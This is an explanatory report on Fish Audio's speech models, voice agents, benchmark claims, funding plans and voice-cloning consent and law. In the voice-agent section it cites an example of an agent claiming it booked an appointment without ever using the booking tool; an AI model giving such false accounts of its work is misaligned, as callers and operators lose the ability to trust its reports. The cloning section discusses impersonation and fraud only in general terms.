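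Several of the rivals were again old models, including ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, from 2023, and MiniMax's Speech-02-HD. S2's win rate of 81.88% was against one OpenAI model, with Gemini as the judge and carefully written directions for S2. People may not prefer S2 to its current competitors that often.

The Audio Turing Test measures whether a Chinese recording sounds like a human or a machine. An automatic judge gave S2 a score of 0.483 on the original texts and 0.515 on rewritten ones. S1 scored 0.479, and the two models' margins of error overlap on the original texts, so S2 was not clearly better without added directions. The researchers say their best score beat the previous record by 30%, but it is only about 24% higher than Seed-TTS's 0.417, the highest outside score in their table. The margins for Fish Audio's models and the outside models also follow different patterns, which suggests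 that the two groups' scores come from different calculations.

#### The Fish Audio Instruction Benchmark

The researchers built their own test to check whether S2 follows individual stage directions. It has about 500 lines in English and 500 in Chinese, with tags at specific positions. In "I read your letter [whispering] last night", S2 passes if the whisper begins at "last". Gemini 3 Pro checks the audio for each effect and rates how natural and expressive the speech is, from 1 to 5.

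S2 carried out 98.4% of the tags in Chinese and 88.1% in English, compared with 94.2% and 62.6% for S1. The test included no models from other companies, so it shows only Fish Audio's own progress.

This is also the only one of the AI-judged tests for which the report checks the judge against people. Professional annotators assessed 200 clips without knowing Gemini's answers. The two agreed on whether an effect was present in 76.2% of cases, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

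$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers report a kappa of 0.47, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. Gemini's agreement with people was therefore just under halfway between chance and perfect. Its ratings of naturalness and expressiveness matched people's less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.42. Elsewhere, the researchers describe their AI-judged tests as strongly correlated with human perception, which overstates these results.

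Gemini's judgments differed from the annotators' on almost a quarter of the clips, so a score such as 98.4% is much less precise than it looks. The 4-point improvement in Chinese could easily come from Gemini's errors. The 25-point improvement in English is harder to explain that way, since Gemini would have to make very different mistakes with S1's speech than with S2's.

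## Voice agents and the planned use of the money

Good speech is only one part of a phone call with an AI system. The system also has to understand the caller and work out an answer, and Fish Audio wants to use its $52 million to supply more of those parts. In its funding post, Fish Audio described text-to-speech as the part it could build first with a single graphics card. It then named the areas it would work on next:

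- an audio-understanding language model, or "Audio LM", which would take in sound directly and reason about it
- speech-to-speech models, which take in speech and reply in speech
- tools for developers, including the API and closer links with LiveKit and Retell
- a larger team for enterprise customers

Speech Technology's *Fish Audio Raises $52 Million in Seed Funding* lists the same areas and specifies that the enterprise team will work in sales. Neither account gives an amount or a deadline for any area.

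### How a voice agent answers

Suppose a caller asks an online shop, "Has my refund gone through?" A voice agent usually answers with a chain of three models. A speech recognition model turns the caller's words into text. A language model uses that text to look up the order in the shop's records and write a reply. A TTS model then speaks the reply.

Different companies can supply the parts of a voice agent. In Agora's guide to Fish Audio, developers choose their suppliers of speech recognition and language models separately, and Fish Audio provides only the voice. The agent also needs software to coordinate these parts. According to Fish Audio's guide to LiveKit, LiveKit's software does this, detects when the caller has finished speaking, and handles interruptions.

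To save time, each link starts before the previous one has finished. The TTS model can begin speaking once the language model has written a first phrase. This budget shows how long the caller might wait for the first word of the reply:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Silence that signals the end of the question | 300 ms |
| Final transcript | 100 ms |
| First phrase from the language model | 350 ms |
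| First sound from S3 Pro | 80 ms |
| Phone network | 100 ms |
| **Total** | **930 ms** |

Fish Audio measured the S3 Pro figure over the internet. The other figures are round numbers for illustration. Herrera (2026), in *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta*, writes that a one-second pause is acceptable in a text chat but feels awkward in speech, so this reply would arrive just soon enough to avoid an awkward pause.

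S3 Pro accounts for less than a tenth of the wait. With one of the rivals that Fish Audio measured at 235 to 275 milliseconds, the total would be about 1.1 seconds. The time saved is useful, but a slow search of the shop's records could easily cancel it. A faster voice also doesn't shorten the opening silence or the language model's processing time, which together make up 70% of the wait.

The silence is particularly hard to shorten because a gap of 300 milliseconds may mean the caller has finished or is looking for the next digits of her order number. If the agent replies too soon, it interrupts her, but waiting longer delays every reply.

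### Speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model takes in the caller's voice and replies in speech, without converting everything to text in between. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* presents this as a way to avoid the delays and fragile handoffs of chained models.

One model isn't necessarily faster than three, however, because extra reasoning takes time in either design. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of 0.44 seconds to first audio for Deepslate Opal, the fastest speech-to-speech model in its index. GPT-Realtime-2 took 2.33 seconds at its high setting, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview took 2.98. Both slower models scored higher overall than Opal, which scored 62.1% to GPT-Realtime-2's 77.2%.

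Speech-to-speech models have a clearer advantage with the caller's tone. In a chain, the language model receives only the transcript, which may look cheerful when the caller says "Great, another week" sarcastically. A speech-to-speech model also receives the tone, although it may still respond mainly to the words. A chain does better with the agent's own tone, because the language model can write stage directions such as [apologetic] for the TTS model to follow.

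A chain also gives a business more control. The reply exists as text before the caller hears it, so software can check the amount in it against the shop's records and block a mistake. With a speech-to-speech model, an error may already be on its way to the caller by the time a transcript is ready. The business can also replace a weak component of the chain without changing the others.

An agent can fail to do its job even when the transcript is perfect. Cekura, a company that tests voice agents, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked an appointment but never uses the booking tool. A tester has to check the record of tool use as well as the conversation, whichever design the agent has.

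Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* compares 20 systems of both kinds. Another AI system played the caller in simulated airline calls about rebooked flights, cancellations and vouchers. The researchers found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and conversation quality, so a pleasant demonstration call is poor evidence that an agent can complete a task.

Some newer products combine the designs. GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation but can pass difficult questions and tool use to a separate text model. This gives the business some of the control it would have with a chain, but it still has to make sure the speaking model repeats the text model's answer correctly.

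### Listening while talking

Most voice agents take turns, like people using walkie-talkies, but a full-duplex system listens while it talks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a model that can say "mhmm" to show attention, or stay quiet while the user thinks.

The harder task is to interpret what the caller says while the agent is talking. If the agent is reading out her refund, it should continue when she says "mm-hm" but stop when she says "no, the other order". A detector that stops the agent at any sound from the caller would wrongly stop it at "mm-hm".

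Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live shows one way to handle this. According to the Chinese news article *千问Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live发布* (凤凰网, 2026), the model puts the caller's speech and its own speaking state on one timeline as two streams. It extends this timeline continuously, so it decides when to speak as well as what to say. If it stops or interrupts by mistake, it can use the context to recover. A background model or a business's own agent does slow tasks while the conversation continues, and the caller can change or cancel a request before the task is done.

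凤凰网 reported that the model kept talking through 97% of brief acknowledgements from the user and took its turn correctly in 99% of smooth handovers. But on a separate benchmark, FDB-V3, its success rate on the first attempt was only 58%. Good timing makes a call feel natural, but it doesn't ensure that the agent completes the caller's request, such as a refund.

Full-duplex speech also costs more to run. Herrera notes that it increases GPU use, probably because the model has to process sound throughout the call, including while the agent is speaking. A chain can leave its language model and TTS model idle while the caller talks.

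### What Live 3 does

Fish Audio's full-duplex model is Live 3. Foroudian wrote in *Fish Audio voice agents for customer support* on 17 November 2026 that Live 3 gives short acknowledgements and adapts when a caller interrupts or changes direction. It spoke only English at launch. Businesses use Live 3 through Fish Audio's agent platform, where they can connect it to their own systems to handle bookings and refunds or have it transfer a call to a person.

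It is unclear whether Live 3 is a complete speech-to-speech model. Foroudian calls it a full-duplex speech model, but also writes that call records show separate delays for speech recognition, the language model and TTS, and that customers pay extra for premium language models. Live 3 most likely works like GPT-Live, managing the conversation while a text model does the reasoning. Alternatively, the platform may have kept the separate delay measurements from its older, chained agents.

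Live 3 normally costs 7 cents a minute but is half price through 31 December 2026. Phone calls add 1 cent a minute, so a four-minute call costs 18 cents during the promotion and 32 cents afterwards, excluding any charge for a premium language model.

These prices show why Fish Audio would want to sell agents as well as speech. An hour of Live 3 costs $4.20 at the normal rate, more than five times the roughly 80 cents the company charges for an hour of speech, even though the agent speaks for only part of the hour. Agents also cost the company more to provide, so they aren't necessarily five times as profitable.

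Foroudian describes features and prices, but gives no figures for how quickly Live 3 responds or how often it mistakes "mm-hm" for an interruption. These figures matter more to a buyer than the label "full-duplex". Cekura's *Voice AI benchmarks* covers tests of response time and interruption handling for voice agents.

### Why a refund is hard to read aloud

The text of the agent's reply to the caller might be "Your refund of $1,249.50 is on its way to 22 St. James St." Most of the sentence is easy to pronounce, but the amount and the address aren't.

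To read the amount as "one thousand two hundred forty-nine dollars and fifty cents", a TTS model has to say the dollar sign after the number, treat the comma as a separator and read the last two digits as cents. In an order number, it should read the digits 1249 one at a time. The address contains "St." twice, first for "Saint" and then for "Street". Turner points out that people can tell which is meant from the surrounding words in a fraction of a second, while a model without that context has to guess.

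Live calls make this harder because the text arrives in pieces. If the language model has written only "$1," so far, a TTS model that starts at once may say "one dollar". Waiting for the rest delays the reply. Async, a voice AI company, runs its own test of such text through the streaming connections that live agents use, which should expose errors that a test on complete sentences would miss.

Mistakes of this kind are also hard to notice, because a caller who hears the wrong amount in a fluent voice has no text to check it against. Cao told Turner that one of the world's largest banks had said mispronunciation could cost it millions of dollars a day. The article doesn't name the bank or show how the figure was calculated, so the claim is better evidence that mispronunciation worries Fish Audio's customers than of how much it costs them.

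Developers usually avoid the problem by writing rules or by instructing the language model to write numbers as words. Both take work, and a spelled-out amount is harder for software to compare with the shop's records. Turner writes that S3 Pro makes these steps unnecessary because it accepts text as a business stores it and uses the surrounding sentence to choose a reading. In the refund sentence, the first "St." comes before "James", which points to "Saint", and the second follows a name at the end of an address, which points to "Street".

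Cao calls this "context-aware text normalization" but doesn't explain how much of it the neural network does and how much Fish Audio's service does by spelling out numbers and symbols before synthesis. S3 Pro works in 68 languages, 15 fewer than S2.1 Pro, so some customers can't switch to it yet.

The focus on accuracy is a change for the company. In July, Cao argued that most of the industry had worked on getting the words right and had neglected delivery, but the flagship model she introduced in December was built mainly for accuracy.

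Earlier test results support treating these as separate skills. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion and complex pronunciation separately. Deepgram, which sells speech software, highlights the paper's results for OpenAI's gpt-4o-audio-preview, which won 88.84% of comparisons on emotional speech but only 40.40% on complex pronunciation, such as phone numbers and street addresses. A model that reads audiobooks very well can therefore still be unreliable on a refund call.

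### The Artificial Analysis pronunciation test

Artificial Analysis tests this skill with its Pronunciation Robustness benchmark. Every model reads the same English sentences, each with one or more difficult parts, called spans. Reviewers from the Speech Arena's paid panel hear the clips in random order and decide whether each span sounds natural and correct. At least three people judge nearly every clip. A model's score is

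$$\text{score} = \frac{Y}{Y + N},$$

where $Y$ is the number of "yes" answers and $N$ the number of "no" answers.

S3 Pro scored highest at 95.8%, followed by ElevenLabs v4 at 91.7%, S2.1 Pro at 88.1% and Cartesia Sonic 3.6 at 74.4%. S3 Pro's error rate was therefore 4.2%, about half that of ElevenLabs v4 and about a third that of S2.1 Pro. Cao also gives results by category. The examples below come from Artificial Analysis.

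| Category | Example | S3 Pro | S2.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | 6'2", Chapter XVII | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Words that depend on context | "wound" as an injury or as the past tense of "wind" | 97.1% | 86.1% |
| Exact sequences | a.chen@ucsf.edu | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Names and terms | Arkansas, façade | 92.9% | 87.3% |

The refund amount belongs in the first category, where S3 Pro does best. Codes and email addresses belong in the third, where reviewers rejected about one reading in 11. Cao's headline claim of speech "That Gets Every Word Right" is therefore an exaggeration. She claims first place only overall and for shorthand, which suggests other models led in at least some of the remaining categories.

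The overall score is also higher than the plain average of the four categories (94.6%) because it counts every judgement equally, which gives categories with more spans more influence. A business that mostly reads out codes and email addresses should give more weight to the 91.1%.

One call can contain several difficult spans. If each has a 95.8% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting five right in a row is

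$$0.958^5 \approx 0.81.$$

About one such call in five would contain a mistake, compared with nearly one in two for S2.1 Pro. Real calls should go better, because Artificial Analysis deliberately chose difficult spans. Even so, a few percentage points matter to a company that handles thousands of calls a day.

The test's design is strong. People judge the sound directly, attention checks remove careless reviewers, and Artificial Analysis accepts no payment for favourable results. It also sends the text exactly as written and uses each model's default settings, so the score covers the whole service a customer would use, including any software that rewrites the text.

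Each model reads in a single US English voice, so the results don't show how well S3 Pro reads an address in Japanese or in a cloned voice. The scoring also leaves out "I could not tell" answers, so a slurred email address may be excluded from the score instead of counting as an error. Artificial Analysis calculates 95% confidence intervals, but Cao quotes the scores without them, which makes it harder to judge the 4-point lead over ElevenLabs v4.

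### Cekura's test

Cekura's test is closer to a voice agent's work but less useful for choosing between the best models. Cao writes that its sentences contain phone numbers, prices, codes, addresses, medical terms and words that depend on context. Several speech recognition systems transcribe each recording, and a difficult part counts as correct only if they transcribe it correctly.

S3 Pro scored 100% in all four categories, as did three other models. S2.1 Pro and Drama 3 scored 97.3%. S2.1 Pro did much worse in the Artificial Analysis test, so Cekura's test probably has easier sentences, more lenient scoring, or both. It can identify weak models, but it can't rank the top four.

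As in the word error tests, automatic transcription would write "wound" for either pronunciation, so the wrong one could pass unless Cekura checks for it separately. The test can also mark correct speech as wrong. When Gradium, a company that makes speech models, examined the remaining errors in a similar test, it traced almost all of them to faulty transcription, typos in the original text, or two ways of writing the same words. A score of 100% is therefore good evidence that S3 Pro is intelligible, but weaker evidence that a person would accept every reading.

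### What had shipped by December

About four months after the announcement, Fish Audio had made visible progress in some of the areas it named, but not all.

| Plan in July 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audio-understanding language model | Not on the company's list of available models |
| Speech-to-speech models | Live 3, which may still rely on a separate language model |
| Developer tools | A platform for building, testing and monitoring voice agents |
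| Larger enterprise team | Enterprise agreements for S3 Pro, but product releases don't show hiring |

The new money can't have paid for all of Fish Audio's work on voice agents. Its agent platform, Fish Agents, appeared in the company's documentation on 6 August, less than two weeks after the funding announcement. Developers could already give an agent instructions and documents, run scripted tests, connect a phone number and review calls afterwards. The company must have built most of that before July. By September, the documentation also covered using customers' own language models and "warm" transfers, in which the agent briefs a person privately before handing over the call.

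Fish Audio also began working on speech-to-speech well before the round. Its *Fish Agent V0.1 3B* describes a voice-to-voice model that was online by February 2025. The company made it by further training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen text model on 200 billion tokens of voice and text. Live 3 may have benefited as much from that experience as from the $52 million.

Fish Audio's two most prominent releases since July, Drama 3 and S3 Pro, are both text-to-speech models, the category the company said it wanted to move beyond. They came out 11 and 18 weeks after the announcement, and the company may have started work on either before it had the money. S3 Pro does fit the plan to sell to enterprises, since its main market is businesses that handle calls.

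Fish Audio has also expanded in speech recognition, the first step in the chain. In July, Cao listed one speech-to-text model among the company's releases. By early December, Fish Audio's *Available Models* showed four, two for recordings and two for live speech, along with an older one due to retire at the end of the month. These models help Fish Audio supply more of a voice agent itself, but they do less than the audio-understanding model it promised. They can transcribe a caller saying "Great, another week", but an audio-understanding model would also have to recognise that she is annoyed.

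## The community voice library, consent and impersonation

An instant voice clone needs as little as ten seconds of speech, and the recording doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to be copied. If a stranger uploads a clip of an actress from one of her films, the model imitates her just as well as if she had uploaded it herself. For most of the two million voices in its library, Fish Audio relies on the uploader's word that the speaker consented.

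### Adding a voice

Fish Audio's *Professional Voice Cloning* (2026) compares three ways to create a voice.

| Method | What the user supplies | Time needed | Check on the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant clone | At least 10 seconds of audio, in almost any format | About 1 minute | None listed |
| Professional clone | 10 to 180 minutes of clean audio | 1 to 2 hours | Live voice match |
| Voice design | A written description | About 15 seconds | Not applicable |

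An instant clone works from the clip alone. For a professional clone, the system rejects any of the speaker's recordings that have background noise, long silences or sound effects, then trains on the rest. Fish Audio introduced professional clones in June 2026 and gives each paying customer between 1 and 15 slots, so these clones probably make up only a small part of the library.

The user also decides who can find the voice. Novita AI's *Fish Audio Voice Cloning*, a guide for developers who use the models through Novita's servers, lists public, unlisted (open to anyone with the link) and private settings. Public is the default there, so a developer who overlooks the setting publishes the voice. Fish Audio's own plans may also encourage publishing. ClipJury, a review site that earns commission on sign-ups, reported in June that the $15 monthly plan allowed 10 private voices and unlimited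 public ones.

### Who may use a voice, and who gets paid

In its 2024 terms of use, Fish Audio makes uploaders promise that their recordings infringe nobody's rights. Anyone who publishes a voice gives all other users a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable licence to use it on the service. Uploaders can remove their own content at any time, but if they only delete their account, their public voices may stay available.

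The licence gives users little protection if the uploader had no right to the voice. A stranger can't license an actress's voice without her permission, so a game studio that chose it from the library in good faith could still face a claim from her. Fish Audio's terms leave the studio with that risk because they disclaim responsibility for whether material on the service is legal.

The Next Web reported that contributors get paid when someone uses their voice, but Fish Audio's documents don't support this for ordinary uploads. The licence is royalty-free, and the June guide to professional clones describes revenue sharing as a feature the company is still building. Voice actors can negotiate separate licensing deals, which may include payment.

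Users also can't delete a finished professional clone. Fish Audio says this is because its planned payment system needs stable records. A voice actor who signs up early gives up the option of deleting the clone in return for income that doesn't exist yet. In *Voice Ownership Needs an Exit Door, Not Just an Onboarding Flow*, a post on a site for software developers, Chefbc2k argues that creators don't really own their voice on a platform if they can join in 20 minutes but can't withdraw.

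### Having a copy removed

The Next Web points out that nothing stops someone from uploading a voice without permission, and that the voice stays in use until its owner notices and complains. Uploaders choose the titles, so the actress would have trouble finding a copy of her voice among two million others if its title didn't include her name.

She then needs a Fish Audio account. Fish Audio (2026) describes two routes in its guide to takedown requests. To start the faster one, she chooses a copyright complaint from the menu on the voice's page. Since July 2026, that choice has opened a Voice Ownership Dispute, which includes a check of her own voice.

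She can instead file a support case by hand, attaching a government photo ID and evidence that connects her to the voice, such as film credits, press coverage or a contract. An agent who files for her also needs a signed letter of authorisation. Fish Audio won't act on a complaint that merely says a voice "sounds like me".

This manual route works better for a film actress than for a teacher whose lectures are online, because the teacher may have no credits or contracts to show. The newer voice check should help people like the teacher.

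According to The Next Web, Fish Audio says removals now finish in under three minutes. 中财网's *AI语音黑马Fish Audio获5000万美元种子融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes three minutes as the fastest case, counted from when the creator submits a voice sample. By that count, the figure excludes the time before the actress noticed the copy, which could be months. Neither article gives an average time or the share of complaints that succeed.

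Under the 2024 terms, Fish Audio can notify the uploader after removing a voice, and the uploader may send a counter-notice claiming a right to the material. Unless the actress then goes to court, the company may restore the voice, typically after 10 to 14 business days. The terms predate the Voice Ownership Dispute process, so the company may now handle objections differently.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the legal basis for these requests, is also an awkward fit. It protects platforms from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they remove material promptly after a valid notice. But copyright covers the recording of the actress, which the film studio may own, not the sound of her voice. Fish Audio offers performers more than the DMCA requires by accepting proof that a voice is theirs. Because the DMCA's protection is limited to copyright claims, it wouldn't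 protect the company from a claim based on the actress's rights in her voice.

### What removal leaves behind

Taking down the library page doesn't necessarily remove copies other users have saved. Rettighedsalliancen, a Danish organisation for rights holders, had clones of David Bateson, the voice of the video game *Hitman*, removed from ElevenLabs' public library. It found that the clones remained in users' private libraries for up to two years, and that one clone could have 7,500 users. Fish Audio's takedown guide doesn't cover what happens to saved copies.

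Removal also has no effect on S2 Pro's downloadable weights. They contain no copy of the actress's voice that Fish Audio could delete, and anyone who has both the weights and a recording of her can imitate her without contacting the company's servers. The weights' licence lets Fish Audio withdraw permission from a user who breaks the rules (Fish Audio, 2026), but the company can't delete files from that person's computer and may never learn who the person is.

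Once a user has downloaded the finished audio and posted it elsewhere, the actress has to complain to each site that hosts it. *How to File a YouTube Takedown if Your Voice Has Been Cloned*, a guide for voice artists, notes that cloned audio on YouTube rarely carries the artist's name, and that artists often learn of it from colleagues who recognise the voice.

The person behind a clone may also be anonymous. The French actor Denis Podalydès filed a complaint after a YouTube channel earned money from dozens of videos imitating his voice. A Paris court ordered Google to identify the channel's creator, according to the OECD's *French Actor Denis Podalydès Sues Over AI-Generated Deepfake Voice on YouTube* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its AI incidents database.

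### The French actors' case

The best-documented complaint against Fish Audio comes from eight French dubbing actors, including the French voices of Harrison Ford, Julia Roberts and Angelina Jolie. On 30 January 2026, they sent formal demands to Fish Audio and another US platform, VoiceDub, over alleged AI clones of their voices. Particle.news' *Eight French Dubbing Actors Serve US AI Firms Over Alleged Voice Cloning* reports that a court officer had documented that the clones were on the platforms. The actors gave the companies eight days to remove the clones and demanded €20,000 each in damages.

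VoiceDub took down about a dozen voices in February, while Fish Audio's stayed up, according to Particle.news' *VoiceDub Pulls Alleged French Voice Clones After Legal Threats*. The group of actors grew to 25. *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA* (del Amo, 2026) reports, based on French press coverage, that Fish Audio agreed to remove 47 voice models about two months after the first demand. The OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026) gives 47 as the total for both platforms, so Fish Audio's share is uncertain.

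By November, the actors were still trying to collect the money. At €20,000 each, the total would be €500,000, roughly 1% of Fish Audio's seed round. A ban in France would matter more to the company, and the actors' lawyer, Jonathan Elkaim, hopes to stop the platforms from operating there if they refuse to follow French and European law. No court has ruled on the claims, and removing a voice isn't an admission that hosting it was illegal.

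Still, the case is hard to reconcile with Fish Audio's *Is There an AI That Can Clone Famous Voices?*, which says every voice in the library is either synthetic or contributed with consent. Another Fish Audio page, *Copyrighted Voice (Don't use this)*, advertises a public voice with that title as trusted by more than 39,105 creators. It is unclear who posted the voice or whether the title is a joke or a real warning, but the wording evidently didn't keep the voice out of the library.

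Other complaints are less specific. The Next Web reported that creators had found their voices uploaded without consent earlier in 2026 and that takedowns were slow. Fish Audio responded with its Voice Ownership Dispute process. In Spain, unnamed industry sources told del Amo about "dozens" of cloned actors, and said platforms usually delete a clone when warned but that it soon reappears. Claudio Serrano, the Spanish voice of Batman, found his name, picture and cloned voice in an online catalogue. Del Amo doesn't name the platform, so Serrano's case isn't evidence against Fish Audio in particular.

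None of these accounts links Fish Audio or Fish Speech to a specific case of telephone fraud. That is weak evidence of safety, because victims usually cannot tell which software produced the voice they heard.

### Whether people and software can recognise a clone

People often can't tell a cloned voice from the real speaker's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran listening experiments for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. When participants compared a cloned voice with the real one, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to decide whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time.

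The participants knew that some of the voices might be fake. Someone who gets an urgent call from a relative has no such warning, and a phone line removes some of the detail that could give a clone away. But unlike someone hearing a recording, the listener can ask questions or hang up and ring back on a known number.

Detection software that does well in the laboratory can do badly on new material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. It scored each detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUC of open-source audio detectors was 48% lower than on older tests, a drop that would reduce even a perfect score to 0.52.

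Both results predate S2 and S3 Pro. Speech models and detectors have changed since, so the exact percentages may not hold for Fish Audio's current models. But the detector results show why a platform can't rely on a detector's old test scores when new speech models appear.

Watermarking avoids some of this guesswork. A watermark is a hidden signal in a recording that software can find but listeners don't notice. A speech service can add one to everything it generates so that others can recognise the output. Researchers have also proposed that speakers watermark their real recordings before publishing them, so that cloning software can detect the mark and block copying of the voice. Editing can damage either kind of watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computers can often switch off the step that adds or checks for it.

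### Checking consent before cloning

The simplest check is a box the user ticks to declare that they have permission to use the voice. It costs almost nothing and stops only people who are honest or careful. In a complaint about Speechify, whose speech model led the Speech Arena in August, the Consumer Federation of America argues that such self-certification gives no meaningful protection. It also calls Speechify's script-reading check deceptive and easy to get around.

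Fish Audio uses a stricter check for professional clones. The speaker reads a randomly chosen passage aloud, live, and the system compares the voiceprint with the uploaded recordings, so a studio that wants to clone an actor's voice needs the actor to do the reading. The company says there is "no way around the microphone", but it gives no error rates, so the strength of the check is unknown. Fish Audio's *Voice Cloning* advertises "consent verification" for a quick clone made from ten seconds of audio, but the June comparison lists none for instant clones.

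Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a design that would suit instant cloning. The speaker reads a sentence of about 20 words that states their consent and names the model, which makes the consent specific to that model. The system records the sentence directly from a microphone and can use the recording as the reference clip. This adds only a few seconds to the process.

Some rivals limit where cloning is available or who can use the cloned voice. Google's Gemini 3.8 models can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio, but not in the European Economic Area, where users can still design new voices, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026). SpeechGen keeps every clone private to the account that made it and has no shared library, according to its *Voice Cloning Service Terms of Use*. A user could still clone someone's voice without permission, but other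 users couldn't access the clone. ElevenLabs' system for paying voice actors includes creator verification, according to Chefbc2k.

Checking for consent before a voice is cloned puts the burden on the person who wants the clone, rather than leaving the person who was copied to seek its removal. That seems fairer, but a live check that requires the speaker to read a passage aloud would also block some sympathetic uses. Fish Audio promotes cloning as a way to preserve "a loved one's voice", and a person who has died or has already lost the ability to speak can't pass such a check. A service could make exceptions, but staff would have to review them.

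A third option is to compare new uploads with voices that the service has already removed. This could stop the reappearances that Spanish actors describe, and the French actors want platforms to refuse unapproved copies in the first place. But some people sound alike. Suppose the service blocks 10,000 voices and its software wrongly matches one pair of different speakers in 100,000. The chance that it would stop an innocent upload is then

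$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or almost one in ten. These figures are invented, but they show why a long list would need a very accurate voiceprint system or a quick appeal. The service would also have to store the voiceprints of people who had asked it to stop using their voices.

### The case for open access, and the objections

Jin, Liao and Li (2026) list personalised speech interfaces, accessibility tools and film dubbing among the benefits of voice cloning, but also warn of fraud and impersonation. A clone could let a person who is losing their speech keep talking in a familiar voice, or let an actor be dubbed into a language they don't know. The paper's second author is Xinting Liao, not Fish Audio's Shijia Liao.

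Downloadable weights also let researchers examine the model and test defences against it, and let patients keep their recordings on their own computers. In its funding post, Fish Audio credited its community with testing languages and accents that its own team would never have thought of. Withholding the weights now would do little to prevent misuse, because S2 Pro is already in circulation and other companies have released capable models.

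These arguments support open models more than they support an open library. A researcher doesn't need a public catalogue of recognisable actors, and a patient can use a private clone. Fish Audio could require consent for every public voice and still give away the weights. The library would grow more slowly, which is probably the main drawback for the company.

Performers object most to losing control over how their voices are used. Françoise Cadol recorded the French voice of Lara Croft, the heroine of the *Tomb Raider* games, from 1996 to 2008. She told the Associated Press that she learned of her clone from upset fans minutes after a game update came out (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle* (Mouron, 2026) reports that the publisher stopped using the clone after a formal demand.

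In February 2026, some 4,000 French artists signed a newspaper article condemning unauthorised cloning, although it called AI "extraordinarily valuable in certain fields", according to Dawn's *French cinema stars warn AI is ‘plundering’ industry* (2026). Some performers welcome cloning on agreed terms, including Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey, who have licensed their voices to ElevenLabs. Others refuse at any price, such as Miguel Ángel Jenner, who dubs Samuel L. Jackson in Spain and has said he will take his voice to the grave.

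Fraud investigators worry more about people being deceived by a voice they trust. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages that impersonated senior US officials. Consent rules for a public library do little to prevent this kind of crime, because a fraudster can use a private clone or an open model. The rules would mostly help performers, whose recognisable voices attract users to a catalogue.

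Osuke Honda of Coreline Ventures, which co-led the funding round, told The Next Web that the community would be a lasting advantage only if creators trusted the platform. He said consent, transparency and attribution had to be part of the product from the start. Most of the library predates the professional clone's voice check, so Fish Audio would have to apply new rules to old uploads to meet that standard.

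### The law in December 2026

In the United States, copyright gives little protection to a voice. The leading case on AI clones is *Lehrman v. Lovo*, which two voice actors brought against a speech company. J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, issued the main opinion on 10 July 2025, according to DDG's *Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that he dismissed the copyright claims over cloned output because copyright protects the original recording, not an imitation of the voice. He also dismissed the claim over training, but let the actors refile it with more detail about how the training worked.

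The actors did better under state law, as Oetken let them pursue claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection statutes. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. This right can cover imitations. In 1988, a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over a sound-alike in a commercial.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices and can also make a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice without permission. Fish Audio could argue that its software has many lawful purposes, but that argument would be weaker for a catalogue entry built around one actor's voice.

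A case against the music generator Suno may clarify how state law applies to AI companies. Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse Suno of exploiting their identities, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The Tokyo Ticker reported in November that they rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states and that a judge in Massachusetts had allowed the case to continue (*Your voice is not a genre*, 2026). Book narrators have filed separate lawsuits over the use of voices to develop AI. By August, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss those suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

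The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice or face, with a takedown system for online platforms. The Act would suit a complaint about a cloned voice better than the DMCA does. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Performers can make several arguments under European law. Del Amo lists three made by the French actors: Article 9 of the Civil Code protects a person's voice as part of their personality, a voice is biometric data that companies may process only with explicit consent under EU data protection law, and the platforms compete unfairly by exploiting the actors' reputations. The actors' lawyers also argue that US platforms must follow French law because they offer their services to the French public. These arguments are plausible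 but untested against Fish Audio. The data protection argument may have the widest reach because it would apply to private clones as well as public ones.

The EU's AI Act deals with labels rather than consent. Under Article 50, companies that provide systems for generating audio must mark the output so that software can detect it, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Exceptions include lighter disclosure rules for obviously artistic work. Open-source systems are generally exempt from the Act, but not from these duties. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, though the EU has since changed several of the Act's deadlines.

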